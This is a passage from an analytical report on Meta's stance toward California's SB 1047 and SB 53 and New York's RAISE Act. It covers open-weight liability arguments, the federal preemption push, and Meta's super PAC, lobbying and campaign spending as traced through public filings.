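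If the stranger then used the model in an attack on a power grid, Meta's liability would depend on what the model had contributed and on what Meta had done before release. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that Meta's release had not caused or materially enabled. Meta would therefore not be liable if the attacker could have managed just as well without the model. If the model had made a real difference, the quality of Meta's testing would matter most. Meta would have a good defense if it had tried to retrain the model for such attacks and found no dangerous ability, but a poor one if its tests had revealed the ability and it had relied on refusals that it knew users could remove.

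The amended bill's exclusions and standard of care limited developers' liability, so an industry coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, was wrong to claim that the bill still made them "liable for any potential harm" from a model built on theirs. Sherman's narrower complaint was sounder. Meta cannot watch for misuse or close accounts once it has published a model's weights, so it would have to make the model itself safe, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or keep the weights private. A company that hosted its model could comply more easily.

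That difference matters only for models that could contribute to mass casualties or similar harm. People who think such models should stay private would see the extra difficulty as a reason to support the bill.

### Independent critics and the bill's defenders

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) offered some of the most careful criticism of the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 8, a week before the main amendments. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that works on open models. All three organizations were independent of Meta and had no frontier model to protect, but they had their own interest in open release. They supported the bill's goals and its plan for public computing.

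They made four requests in their letter, and the amendments partly met most of them. They asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", and legislators replaced the phrase. They thought the planned Frontier Model Division had too much freedom to decide which models were covered. Legislators dropped the division and gave the task to an existing agency, with the Board of Frontier Models overseeing its work. They found the definition of "open-source" too narrow for models released with legal or technical restrictions, and the final bill did not define the term.

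The fourth request concerned derivatives, the versions of a model that other people make. The June text required a developer to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives, and the groups doubted that anyone acting in good faith could do so. They compared open models to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak against the final text, because a word processor does not materially enable a crime that could be committed without it. The groups' concern about testing was stronger, because the final bill still required tests that covered derivatives, and nobody can test every version that strangers might make. The bill asked only for reasonable care in this testing, which reduces the problem but leaves a developer unsure how much testing is enough.

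Mozilla said in a separate statement that month, *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), that a few large companies already dominated AI and that the bill would make this worse.

In the August 7 letter published by Democrats on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren agreed with Sherman that developers would naturally stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse. She also cited a July report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them at that time. That advice conflicts with SB 1047 less than she implied, because the bill would not have restricted even the largest Llama model then available.

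Her letter was weaker on shutdown, where she warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any moment. This warning did not apply to published weights, as Wiener pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. A startup that rents access to a hosted model does face that risk, but it would face it without the bill too, and it can avoid it by using published weights.

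After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Assembly speaker (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised the new public reporting but still opposed the bill. They argued that a developer elsewhere could publish a dangerous derivative and Californians could download it, which no change to the bill's definitions could prevent. They thought that controls on the physical materials for making weapons would do more good. Wiener maintained that the bill covered any company doing business in California, but Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the July text did not say so, and neither does the chapter of the final bill that sets out developers' duties. Even on Wiener's reading, the state would have struggled to enforce the law against a foreign developer with no business there. This reduces the safety benefit of restricting Meta but does not eliminate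 it, since a foreign developer might not have published an equally capable model.

Wiener defended the bill well on liability by pointing out that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary tort law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that such liability is limited in practice for software, because contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. But SB 1047 was about deaths, injuries and damage to property, and the victims of an attack would usually have no contract with Meta. The firm was right that the bill added to existing law, since it allowed the state to sue before anyone was harmed.

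Gandhi also pointed to the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White House. Those commitments support the case for the testing duties better than the case for the release ban, because a company that promises to test its models has not agreed to let a court decide whether it may publish them.

The defenders were right about who had duties under the final text and about shutdown, but the critics were also right that a developer that released weights would have had to answer for risks it could no longer control. The two sides disagreed about whether preventing some catastrophic misuse was worth losing some open models, which cannot be settled from the bill's wording.

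### Direct and indirect effects on startups

The bill would have placed almost no direct burden on startups, but Wiener's claim that it "doesn't cover startups" was too broad. Its tests concerned the cost of a model, not the size of the company, so a young company that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model would have had the same duties as Meta. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that several startups it funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training. Some of them might have been covered, although money raised is not the same as the cost of one training run. They were not the small businesses that Sherman described, which build on models that others have paid to train.

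A startup that ran a very large computing cluster would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and assess whether they planned to do so. This too would have affected very few companies.

The indirect burden on startups is harder to judge. They would have had fewer models to use if Meta published fewer, and the bill did give Meta a reason to hold some back. But startups could still have used Llama 3.1 405B and every smaller model, because the bill covered none of these, as well as larger models that passed their safety assessments. The models Meta might have withheld were future ones above both thresholds whose risks were serious or uncertain enough for its lawyers to advise against release.

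The text of SB 1047 shows what the law would have required, but not how many open-weight models developers would have withheld because of it. A cautious company might have withheld models that it could lawfully publish, while a company that gained a great deal from open release might have paid for the tests and audits and published anyway. A developer that spent $100 million training a 10^26 FLOP model could probably have afforded an annual audit, but an open-ended risk of damages is harder to budget for. Meta's later decisions about releasing weights, which it made without SB 1047 in force, are better evidence than the bill's text of how much regulation influenced the company.

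### Which objections survive against SB 53

Little of Sherman's argument about open weights applies to SB 53. The law does cover publishing a model, because its definition of "deploy", as summarized by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. But the resulting duties are mainly to disclose information. If Meta publishes a frontier model and someone else removes its safeguards, Meta has not broken the law merely because it could not prevent this.

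Meta's safety framework has to describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights", wording that accommodates developers who intend to release their weights. If someone uses a modified copy of a Meta model to cause a catastrophe, Meta may have to report the incident, which it can do without controlling the copy.

Publishing weights still carries some legal risk. Meta must follow its own framework, so the state could seek a penalty if Meta promised not to publish models above a certain level of danger and then published one. Meta could change the promise, but it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that stated its policy accurately and followed it would face little legal risk from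 publishing weights.

Sherman's complaint about missing test standards also largely doesn't apply to SB 53, because each company describes its own methods. Critics could fairly call this a weakness, since a company can comply by writing a lenient framework and following it.

Neither of the fine-tuning companies in the earlier examples has duties under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the computation Meta used to train the original model does not count toward a startup's total. A startup that trained its own frontier model would have only the lighter set of duties if its revenue was $500 million or less. Its transparency report would cover basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The startup would also have to comply with the law's whistleblower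 protections. SB 1047 had no lighter set of duties for a company with an expensive model and little revenue.

The indirect argument is also much weaker against SB 53. The bill adds paperwork for Meta and some embarrassment if its assessments look poor, but it gives the company little legal reason to keep weights private. General objections to state regulation, such as the cost of complying with different laws in different states, still apply, but they are not about open models.

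### Which objections survive against the RAISE Act

Meta's argument applied much more strongly to the RAISE Act as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, because that version kept a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A developer that published weights would again have had to judge how others might use them.

The bill limited responsibility more explicitly than SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and that those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. These conditions would have helped Meta more if an unusually skilled attacker had added a dangerous ability to a harmless model than if the attacker had only removed the refusals from a model that already had the ability, since that kind of misuse is easy to foresee. The Forum labeled the ban "Strict Liability", which is misleading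 because strict liability applies however careful a defendant was, while this ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable.

The direct burden on startups was again small. The original bill set a $100 million cost threshold for models as well as for developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A company spending $2 million or $15 million to adapt a Llama model would therefore not have been covered. The argument that the bill would hurt startups indirectly, because fewer models would be published, applied to this version almost as strongly as it had to SB 1047.

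New York never enforced that version. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still mentions developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but only in its statement of intent, and like SB 53 it has no release ban. Meta's case about open weights is therefore about as weak against the amended act as it is against SB 53. A developer could reasonably worry about the binding rules New York's new office can still write, but that concern is about future regulation and applies equally to companies that keep their weights private.

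## Meta's statements on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a national standard

SB 53 dropped most of what Sherman had objected to on behalf of open-weight developers. Meta's public tone softened, and in 2025 its spokespeople described the bill in mildly favorable terms, even though reporters listed Meta among the companies lobbying on it. Meta was also asking the federal government to override state AI laws, which California legislators could not do by amending the bill.

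### SB 53: lobbying and mild praise

While SB 53 was still in the legislature, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that tech companies were less vocal than they had been about SB 1047 but were "still quietly pushing back". Meta had spent $518,000 that spring lobbying against tech bills in California, according to a Politico story summarized in PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills*. That figure covers several bills, so it does not show how hard Meta lobbied on SB 53.

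Meta's first clear public comment on SB 53 came in September 2025, when the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* quoted Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan, who said the bill was "a step in that direction", meaning toward balanced regulation, but that parts of it could be better. At the same stage a year earlier, Meta had called SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, "not ready to become law". If Meta had wanted him to veto SB 53 too, this was the time to ask publicly, but Cullinan's comment did not help Newsom justify a veto.

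Newsom signed the bill on September 29. That day Christopher Sgro, another Meta spokesperson, said the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". He added that Meta looked forward to working with California lawmakers on rules that protected consumers while "fueling innovation and economic growth".

Accounts conflict on what Meta had done before then. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), which quotes Sgro, described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta, but also reported that neither had publicly opposed the bill. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* listed both companies "among the largest and most vocal opponents". Politico's account of Meta's public position is better supported, since GovTech quotes a letter from OpenAI and a comment from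 Andreessen Horowitz but nothing from Meta. The United States Studies Centre described Meta's position as "soft support" combined with a warning about differing state laws.

A company can lobby against a bill and later welcome it without contradicting itself, because companies often lobby for amendments. In its September 11 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed many changes that legislators had made to answer opponents. They had cut the penalties, dropped the audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and struck the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Developers would also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The committee attributed these changes to the opposition in general, so Meta's influence on them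 is unknown. But a company that had wanted a narrower bill would have had reason to be fairly content by September.

Meta's view of SB 53 since the law took effect in January 2026 is less clear. Sgro praised the law but did not promise to defend it, so Meta could ask Congress to override it without contradicting anything he said.

### The RAISE Act: Meta's lobbying and its associations' letters

Meta does not appear to have taken a public position of its own on the RAISE Act, but it did lobby in New York. On December 3, 2025, while Governor Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. This is good evidence that Meta cared about the outcome, but it does not show whether Meta wanted to defeat the bill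 or change it.

The public opposition came from associations. The AI Alliance (2025), which Meta and IBM had launched, wrote to the leaders of both chambers on June 10, 2025, presenting itself as speaking for "the open source AI community". It warned that the bill would harm New York as a center of AI innovation. In its summary of the letter, it argued that the bill made developers liable for later uses they could not control and would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in the state.

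This argument essentially repeated the case against SB 1047. It fitted the New York bill better than SB 53 because the New York bill still included a release ban at the time. But the claim about blocking releases was overstated, since the ban would not have applied to a model whose remaining risk was reasonable.

The Alliance also advertised against the bill. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the campaign had cost between $17,000 and $25,000 over about a month and might have reached more than two million people. The estimate came from Meta's Ad Library, a public record of advertising on Meta's platforms. The sum is a poor measure of how much Meta was willing to spend, because it is tiny for a company of Meta's size and Meta is only one of the Alliance's many members. Meta sold the advertising space, but that does not make it a sponsor of the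 message.

A separate group, AIN, spent much more. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, AIN signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act alone appeared more than six million times. AIN's budget should not be added to Meta's or the Alliance's.

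Eight organizations, including the Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice, signed a joint letter against the bill, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Meta did not sign it, but several of the signers had also opposed California's SB 1047. The letter asked lawmakers to instead promote industry best practices, fund safety research and enforce existing laws against misuse.

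### From open weights to a patchwork

Sherman had already complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would fragment regulation, but his letter was mainly about open release. In 2025, Meta emphasized fragmentation over open release, at least when talking about the states.

Meta sent comments to the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that most of the document was about open models. Meta argued that federal export controls on open models "would take the U.S. out of that race" with China and let companies such as DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open models, set the world's standard. Platformer noted that Meta had taken this position before most people had heard of DeepSeek.

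Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes Meta as asking for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". On its face, the request was about how demanding state laws were, and only indirectly about whether they matched. A state law could conflict with that agenda even if every other state had an identical one, and a confusing mix of permissive laws might not conflict with it at all.

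Other companies asked for different things. Google wanted preemption and a unified national framework for frontier models, while OpenAI wanted a national framework that was "purely voluntary". Amazon complained about a growing patchwork but did not ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise it. Platformer found that the word "safety" did not appear in Meta's submission, which makes it hard to read the document as a proposal for a national safety law.

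By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the number of state laws had become a standard objection to state AI legislation. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had warned that dozens of state laws would overburden companies, and had pushed for a federal law to block a patchwork, according to The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). Cullinan and Sgro did not mention open weights in their quoted remarks on SB 53.

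Critics still cited harm to startups, but for a different reason. Sherman had worried that startups would lose the published models they build on. In 2025 Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that SB 53 would lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups lacked the resources to navigate. Unlike Sherman's argument, which depended on a bill discouraging open release, McCune's could apply to any state bill.

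California answered the complaint about shutdown duties by changing a clause, but it could not answer the patchwork argument that way, because that argument objects to states setting their own rules at all. Meta's milder tone on SB 53 fits a sincere worry about open release. Its request for preemption, made six months before SB 53 passed, shows that it also objected to state rules more broadly, regardless of what this bill said about published weights.

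### Is there a patchwork?

The case for one national standard begins with the cost of complying with many state laws. A company that serves the whole country has to read each law, work out which definitions cover its products and keep up with amendments. Large companies can hire lawyers to do this, but small ones may withdraw from the states where it is hardest. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made this argument at a December 2026 panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He added that the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake."

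Schruers's best example was about children's safety online. Some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do it. If two duties actually conflict, a company cannot solve the problem by obeying the stricter law, and one of the legislatures, a court or Congress has to resolve it.

Obsolete found little evidence of such conflicts among state AI laws in mid-2025. When its writer asked supporters of preemption for examples of laws with incompatible requirements, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions raise costs, but a company can usually satisfy several at once. Obsolete also examined an apparent conflict between Colorado, which required employers to keep hiring data, and California, which let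 people have their data deleted. California's law already exempted data that another law required a company to keep.

The frontier laws conflict even less, because New York modeled its amended act on SB 53. A developer that meets New York's shorter reporting deadline will usually meet California's too. New York's registration and rulemaking would add some work, but the heaviest duties in both states apply to large developers, so McCune's startups would have little to comply with unless they were training frontier models.

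SB 53 also makes some concessions to uniformity. It prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models on their own, and it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law. What to know about SB53* quotes an OpenAI statement welcoming the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

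The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast. David Grossman of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, told The New York Times that SB 53 was "a slippery slope" that would lead from California to New York and then Texas. Other states did follow, at least New York and Illinois, but it is less clear that state laws will diverge. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Keith reports that he withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. The bill's main elements match SB 53's, although Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits, which SB 53 does not require.

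Supporters of state laws also reply that there is no national standard to defer to. In an August 2024 interview recounted by Obsolete, Wiener said that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had made the same complaint about a patchwork, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a national privacy law. He accused corporate interests generally of telling states to leave a subject to Congress while "making it impossible for Congress" to act. In its March 2025 submission, Meta requested preemption and did not mention safety. That fits the charge of telling states to leave the subject to Congress, but it does not show that Meta blocked a federal safety law.

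Congress's failure to act explains why a state might legislate, but it does not show that a particular state law is good. But Meta had called SB 53 a positive step, so its remaining case for overriding the law had to rest on the benefits of a better national one.

### Meta and the push for federal preemption

The first serious attempt at preemption included no national rules. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate's version made a state's share of $500 million in new broadband funding depend on accepting the ban. Late revisions shortened the ban to five years and tried to exempt some laws, including ones protecting children online.

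Meta supported the proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation mostly through other organizations. INCOMPAS, a trade body that Meta belongs to, lobbied for the ban on its members' behalf. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* found that companies had left the lobbying largely to trade associations.

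Meta has a more direct link to the campaign for the ban through its reported funding of American Edge, a lobbying group. Obsolete says the group received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, and American Edge told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least $1 million on cable and digital advertisements for the ban. A group with that much funding from one company is unlikely to campaign for long against that company's wishes, but the reported sums do not show that Meta chose or approved this campaign.

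On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had some sympathy for simplifying the rules but opposed the ban because it would have stopped states from acting without giving the country "a national policy as a backstop".

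Republicans tried again that fall, Quinlan reported in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also told White House advisers to draft a preemption law with exceptions for child safety, data centers and the states' own purchasing, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

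An executive order can start lawsuits and put conditions on some grants, but it cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made that objection to each of the administration's moves, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) traces in order. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. EPIC responded that the commission had no power to do this.

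In June 2026 the White House also offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification in exchange for preemption, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). By late November none of these efforts had produced a statute, so SB 53 remained in force.

The most developed proposal in Congress now is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Obernolte had said in early 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing", but he later backed a ban on state AI rules that included no national rules to replace them. His new bill would set national rules on risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan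 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are central subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. An earlier draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), limited the override to three years. Fiefia thinks even that is too long because AI changes so quickly.

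On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, proposed a different approach called "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Her version will have better prospects in the House once Democrats take control in January 2027. It would not give companies uniform rules, because any state could go beyond the federal minimum. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly.

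A bill like Obernolte's tests the patchwork argument better than the 2025 ban did. A developer concerned mainly about inconsistent state laws should be willing to accept national audits in exchange for a single set of rules, while one that objects to the duties themselves would want state laws overridden without the audits.

### When associations are harsher than their members

Trade associations let companies oppose a popular measure without putting their names on the opposition. One tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted a blanket ban on state AI laws but avoided asking for it directly because they feared looking greedy. A political consultant told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had become the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules. Both sources were anonymous, and the consultant was advising groups that opposed the ban, so their accounts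 are useful mainly where other evidence supports them.

A trade association's position on a bill is weak evidence of any one member's position. Meta and Anthropic both belong to TechNet, which opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further, yet Anthropic endorsed the bill. Inferring Meta's position from TechNet's could therefore be a mistake. Associations also tend to represent the views of their most worried members, since members who care less have little reason to object.

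The evidence on preemption is much stronger because it does not depend on Meta's membership in associations. Meta asked for preemption in its own submission, and a group it had heavily funded ran ads supporting the ban. Meta's own statements on SB 53 conflict with the associations', and its reported lobbying could have been meant to stop the bill or to soften it. Because Cullinan spoke favorably while a veto was still possible, softening the bill seems the more likely aim by September, whatever Meta had wanted in the spring.

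Meta lobbied on the RAISE Act but made no comparable statement about it. Hochul removed the release ban that the AI Alliance had criticized and modeled the revised law on SB 53, which Meta had already called a positive step. Meta may have lobbied for that result, or it may have wanted a veto and settled for these changes.

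## Campaign and lobbying filings: where Meta's money went

Meta was putting $65 million into committees that would help elect state politicians in 2026 while its spokespeople were calling SB 53 a positive step. Much of this money can be traced because California and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) require political committees to report their donors and payments. But the reports are easy to misread, because the same dollar may appear in two or three of them when one committee passes money to another, and money that a company gives to a committee may never be spent on an election.

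### Four super PACs, two payments

Meta announced its super PAC, META California, in August 2025 and gave it $20 million. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, and Greg Maurer, another Meta vice president, run it. In Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, a company spokesperson warned that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" and said the committee would back candidates of either party.

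On September 23 Meta announced ATEP, which does similar work in other states. Outside consultants run this one: Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic firm. A Meta spokesperson said only that the investment was in the "tens of millions", according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). ProPublica's *California*, part of a database of political organizations that uses IRS data, records the exact sum, a $45 million contribution to ATEP on September 24. The database sorts organizations by address and ATEP's is in Sausalito, so the money appears under California even though ATEP finances campaigns elsewhere.

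ATEP in turn funds two smaller super PACs, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Both began reporting to the IRS in November 2025 and had no money until the new year. Each took in $2.75 million between January and March 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*. Their combined $5.5 million is close to the rounded figure of $6 million that ProPublica lists for ATEP's contributions to other political organizations.

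That $5.5 million is already included in the $45 million. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* describes the $65 million as going to two committees, ATEP and META California. Meta's political engagement page names all four committees, while an earlier version named only the first two. Treating the four committees as four separate donations would overstate what Meta gave.

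The same database leaves out META California's $20 million because committees that work only on state or local elections and report regularly to a state don't have to itemize their finances for the IRS. ProPublica's $46 million total for Meta therefore covers ATEP and about $1 million in other gifts.

The date of Meta's $20 million payment is less certain. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) puts the transfer in July 2025, a month before the public launch. Both dates can be right if Meta set up and funded the committee before announcing it. Nguyen, in *Meta Creates California Super PAC to Influence AI Industry Politics*, wrote that Meta had "quietly filed" to create it, which fits that order. July is therefore the better date for the payment and August for the launch, although only the committee's own state report could confirm the day.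 Either way, Meta made one $20 million payment, not two.

### What Meta got back and what the committees spent

The committees began refunding Meta in the summer of 2026. ATEP returned $22 million in two payments, in July and August, and META California returned $3 million in August. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites The New York Times for these figures.

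| | Meta put in | Refunded in 2026 | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ATEP** | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| **META California** | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| **Total** | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

ATEP returned nearly half of its money and META California returned 15 percent, so California's share of Meta's net contribution rose from 31 percent to more than 42 percent. Meta may have cared more about its home state, or META California may have committed more of its money by August.

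A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were "adjustments" and declined to explain them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also reportedly canceled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, another pro-AI political group. Two large donors pulling back in the same year might mean that AI money had started to hurt the candidates it was meant to help, but Meta has not said so.

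The remaining $40 million is the most the committees could spend from Meta's contributions. They had spent less than that at every point for which there are figures. By the end of March 2026, Forge the Future Project had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow $694,332, or about $2.05 million of the $5.5 million they had received. Counting the full $5.5 million as election spending for those three months would more than double the actual figure.

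Sources differ widely on how much META California spent supporting Xavier Becerra, a Democrat running for governor of California. CalMatters (2026) lists $478,572 in its voter guide, while Anastasakos gives about $1.2 million. Meta also gave $245,000 from its own funds to a separate pro-Becerra committee in late May, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*, but adding that donation to the lower figure gives only about $724,000. The higher figure may include META California's gifts to other pro-Becerra committees, which the voter guide would list under those committees' names. The lower figure is a safer estimate of what META California spent directly.

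### Meta's other California spending in 2025

Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence California politics in 2025, by CalMatters' count. More than $25 million of that went to 44 political committees, including the $20 million for META California.

Meta gave another $5 million to California Leads, a committee that received the same amount from Google. The only other donor was SV Angel, a venture capital firm. California Leads still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year, so it had spent very little of Meta's money. Meta's other contributions were much smaller. In August, while SB 53 was in the legislature, the company gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 legislators from both parties. The contributions to legislators totaled at most $118,000.

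Meta also spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. This money pays people to make the company's case to officials and does not go to candidates. The annual total presumably includes the $518,000 that Politico reported for that spring.

Meta's third channel was behested payments, California's term for donations a company makes to a charity or other nonprofit at an elected official's request. Meta made 34 of them in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Governor Newsom and legislators from both parties. Newsom received SB 53 that September, so critics could fairly ask whether the payments made officials more receptive to Meta's views. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that such payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making."

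CalMatters also found that Google made one such payment, of $10,000, at the request of Senator Wiener, a year after opposing his SB 1047. Companies evidently make these payments to opponents as well as allies, so the payments look more like a way to maintain relationships than to buy votes.

| Meta's channel in 2025 | Amount | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| **META California** | $20 million | Meta's own super PAC, which later refunded $3 million |
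| **California Leads** | $5 million | A committee shared with Google and SV Angel |
| **Other political committees** | Under $1 million | The Democratic Party, legislators and others |
| **Lobbying** | At least $4.6 million | Advocacy to state officials |
| **Behested payments** | $1.245 million | Nonprofits that officials chose |

These sums come to about $31 million. CalMatters' figure of nearly $30 million matches the contributions and lobbying alone, so it appears to leave out the behested payments. Adding ATEP's $45 million brings Meta's identified spending on state politics that year to about $76 million before refunds. The $65 million total for the super PACs and the $31 million total for California both include META California, so adding them would count it twice.

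The risk of double counting grows each time the money passes to another committee. FPPC's *Top Contributor Lists* (2026) shows that California Leads gave $100,000 to a committee supporting David Penaloza, an Assembly candidate. A California Medical Association committee gave the Penaloza committee $75,000, and Meta is one of the medical association committee's top donors too. Some of Meta's money may therefore have reached the Penaloza committee by two routes, but both intermediaries mixed it with other donors' money. Adding up Meta's gift to California Leads, California Leads' gift to the Penaloza committee, and the advertising that gift paid for would count the same dollars three times.

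Meta's federal giving is separate from its state spending and much smaller. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political money, counts $908,800 in contributions from Meta's federal political action committee and its employees to 176 recipients. The money comes from employees and the committee they fund because companies may not donate to federal candidates. Meta's own $65 million for state elections was about 70 times as much. Axios suggested that Meta favored state elections because Washington had embraced AI and looked unlikely to pass significant technology rules, so active state legislatures had become the companies' biggest problem.

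### Google and the rest of the outside money

Google's spending in California in 2025 included $5 million for California Leads, more than $3.5 million for lobbying and the $10,000 payment that Wiener requested, or about $8.5 million in all. Excluding its own super PAC, Meta spent about $11 million through the same kinds of channels. The two companies thus spent in similar ways, except that Meta also created a $20 million super PAC.

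Google outspent Meta in 2024. CalMatters reports that Google spent $10 million that year to defeat AI regulations and a bill that would have funded journalism. OpenAI and Anthropic spent far less, a little over $155,000 and $200,000, respectively, on lobbying in California in 2025.

Companies focused on AI and cryptocurrency spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, and Meta accounted for about three quarters of it. CalMatters found that the oil and gas industry, long one of the state's largest spenders, spent a similar amount. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant who has worked in California for 30 years, told CalMatters that "in statewide politics it's not a huge amount of money."

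Legislative races cost much less than statewide ones, so the same money can matter more in them. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026), an article mainly about outside groups, puts spending on Assembly and Senate races at more than $128 million as of October 29, up from nearly $100 million in 2024 and $74.2 million in 2022. It also reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests had supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups active in these races and had helped fund five of the ten biggest-spending committees.

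The 20 percent figure describes contributions to the groups, which can save their money or use it in other contests. It does not necessarily mean that the industry spent 20 percent of the $128 million, or about $26 million, on legislative races. Nor can META California's $17 million net contribution be treated as legislative spending alone, because it also had to cover the governor's race and ballot measures.

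### What Meta said the money was for

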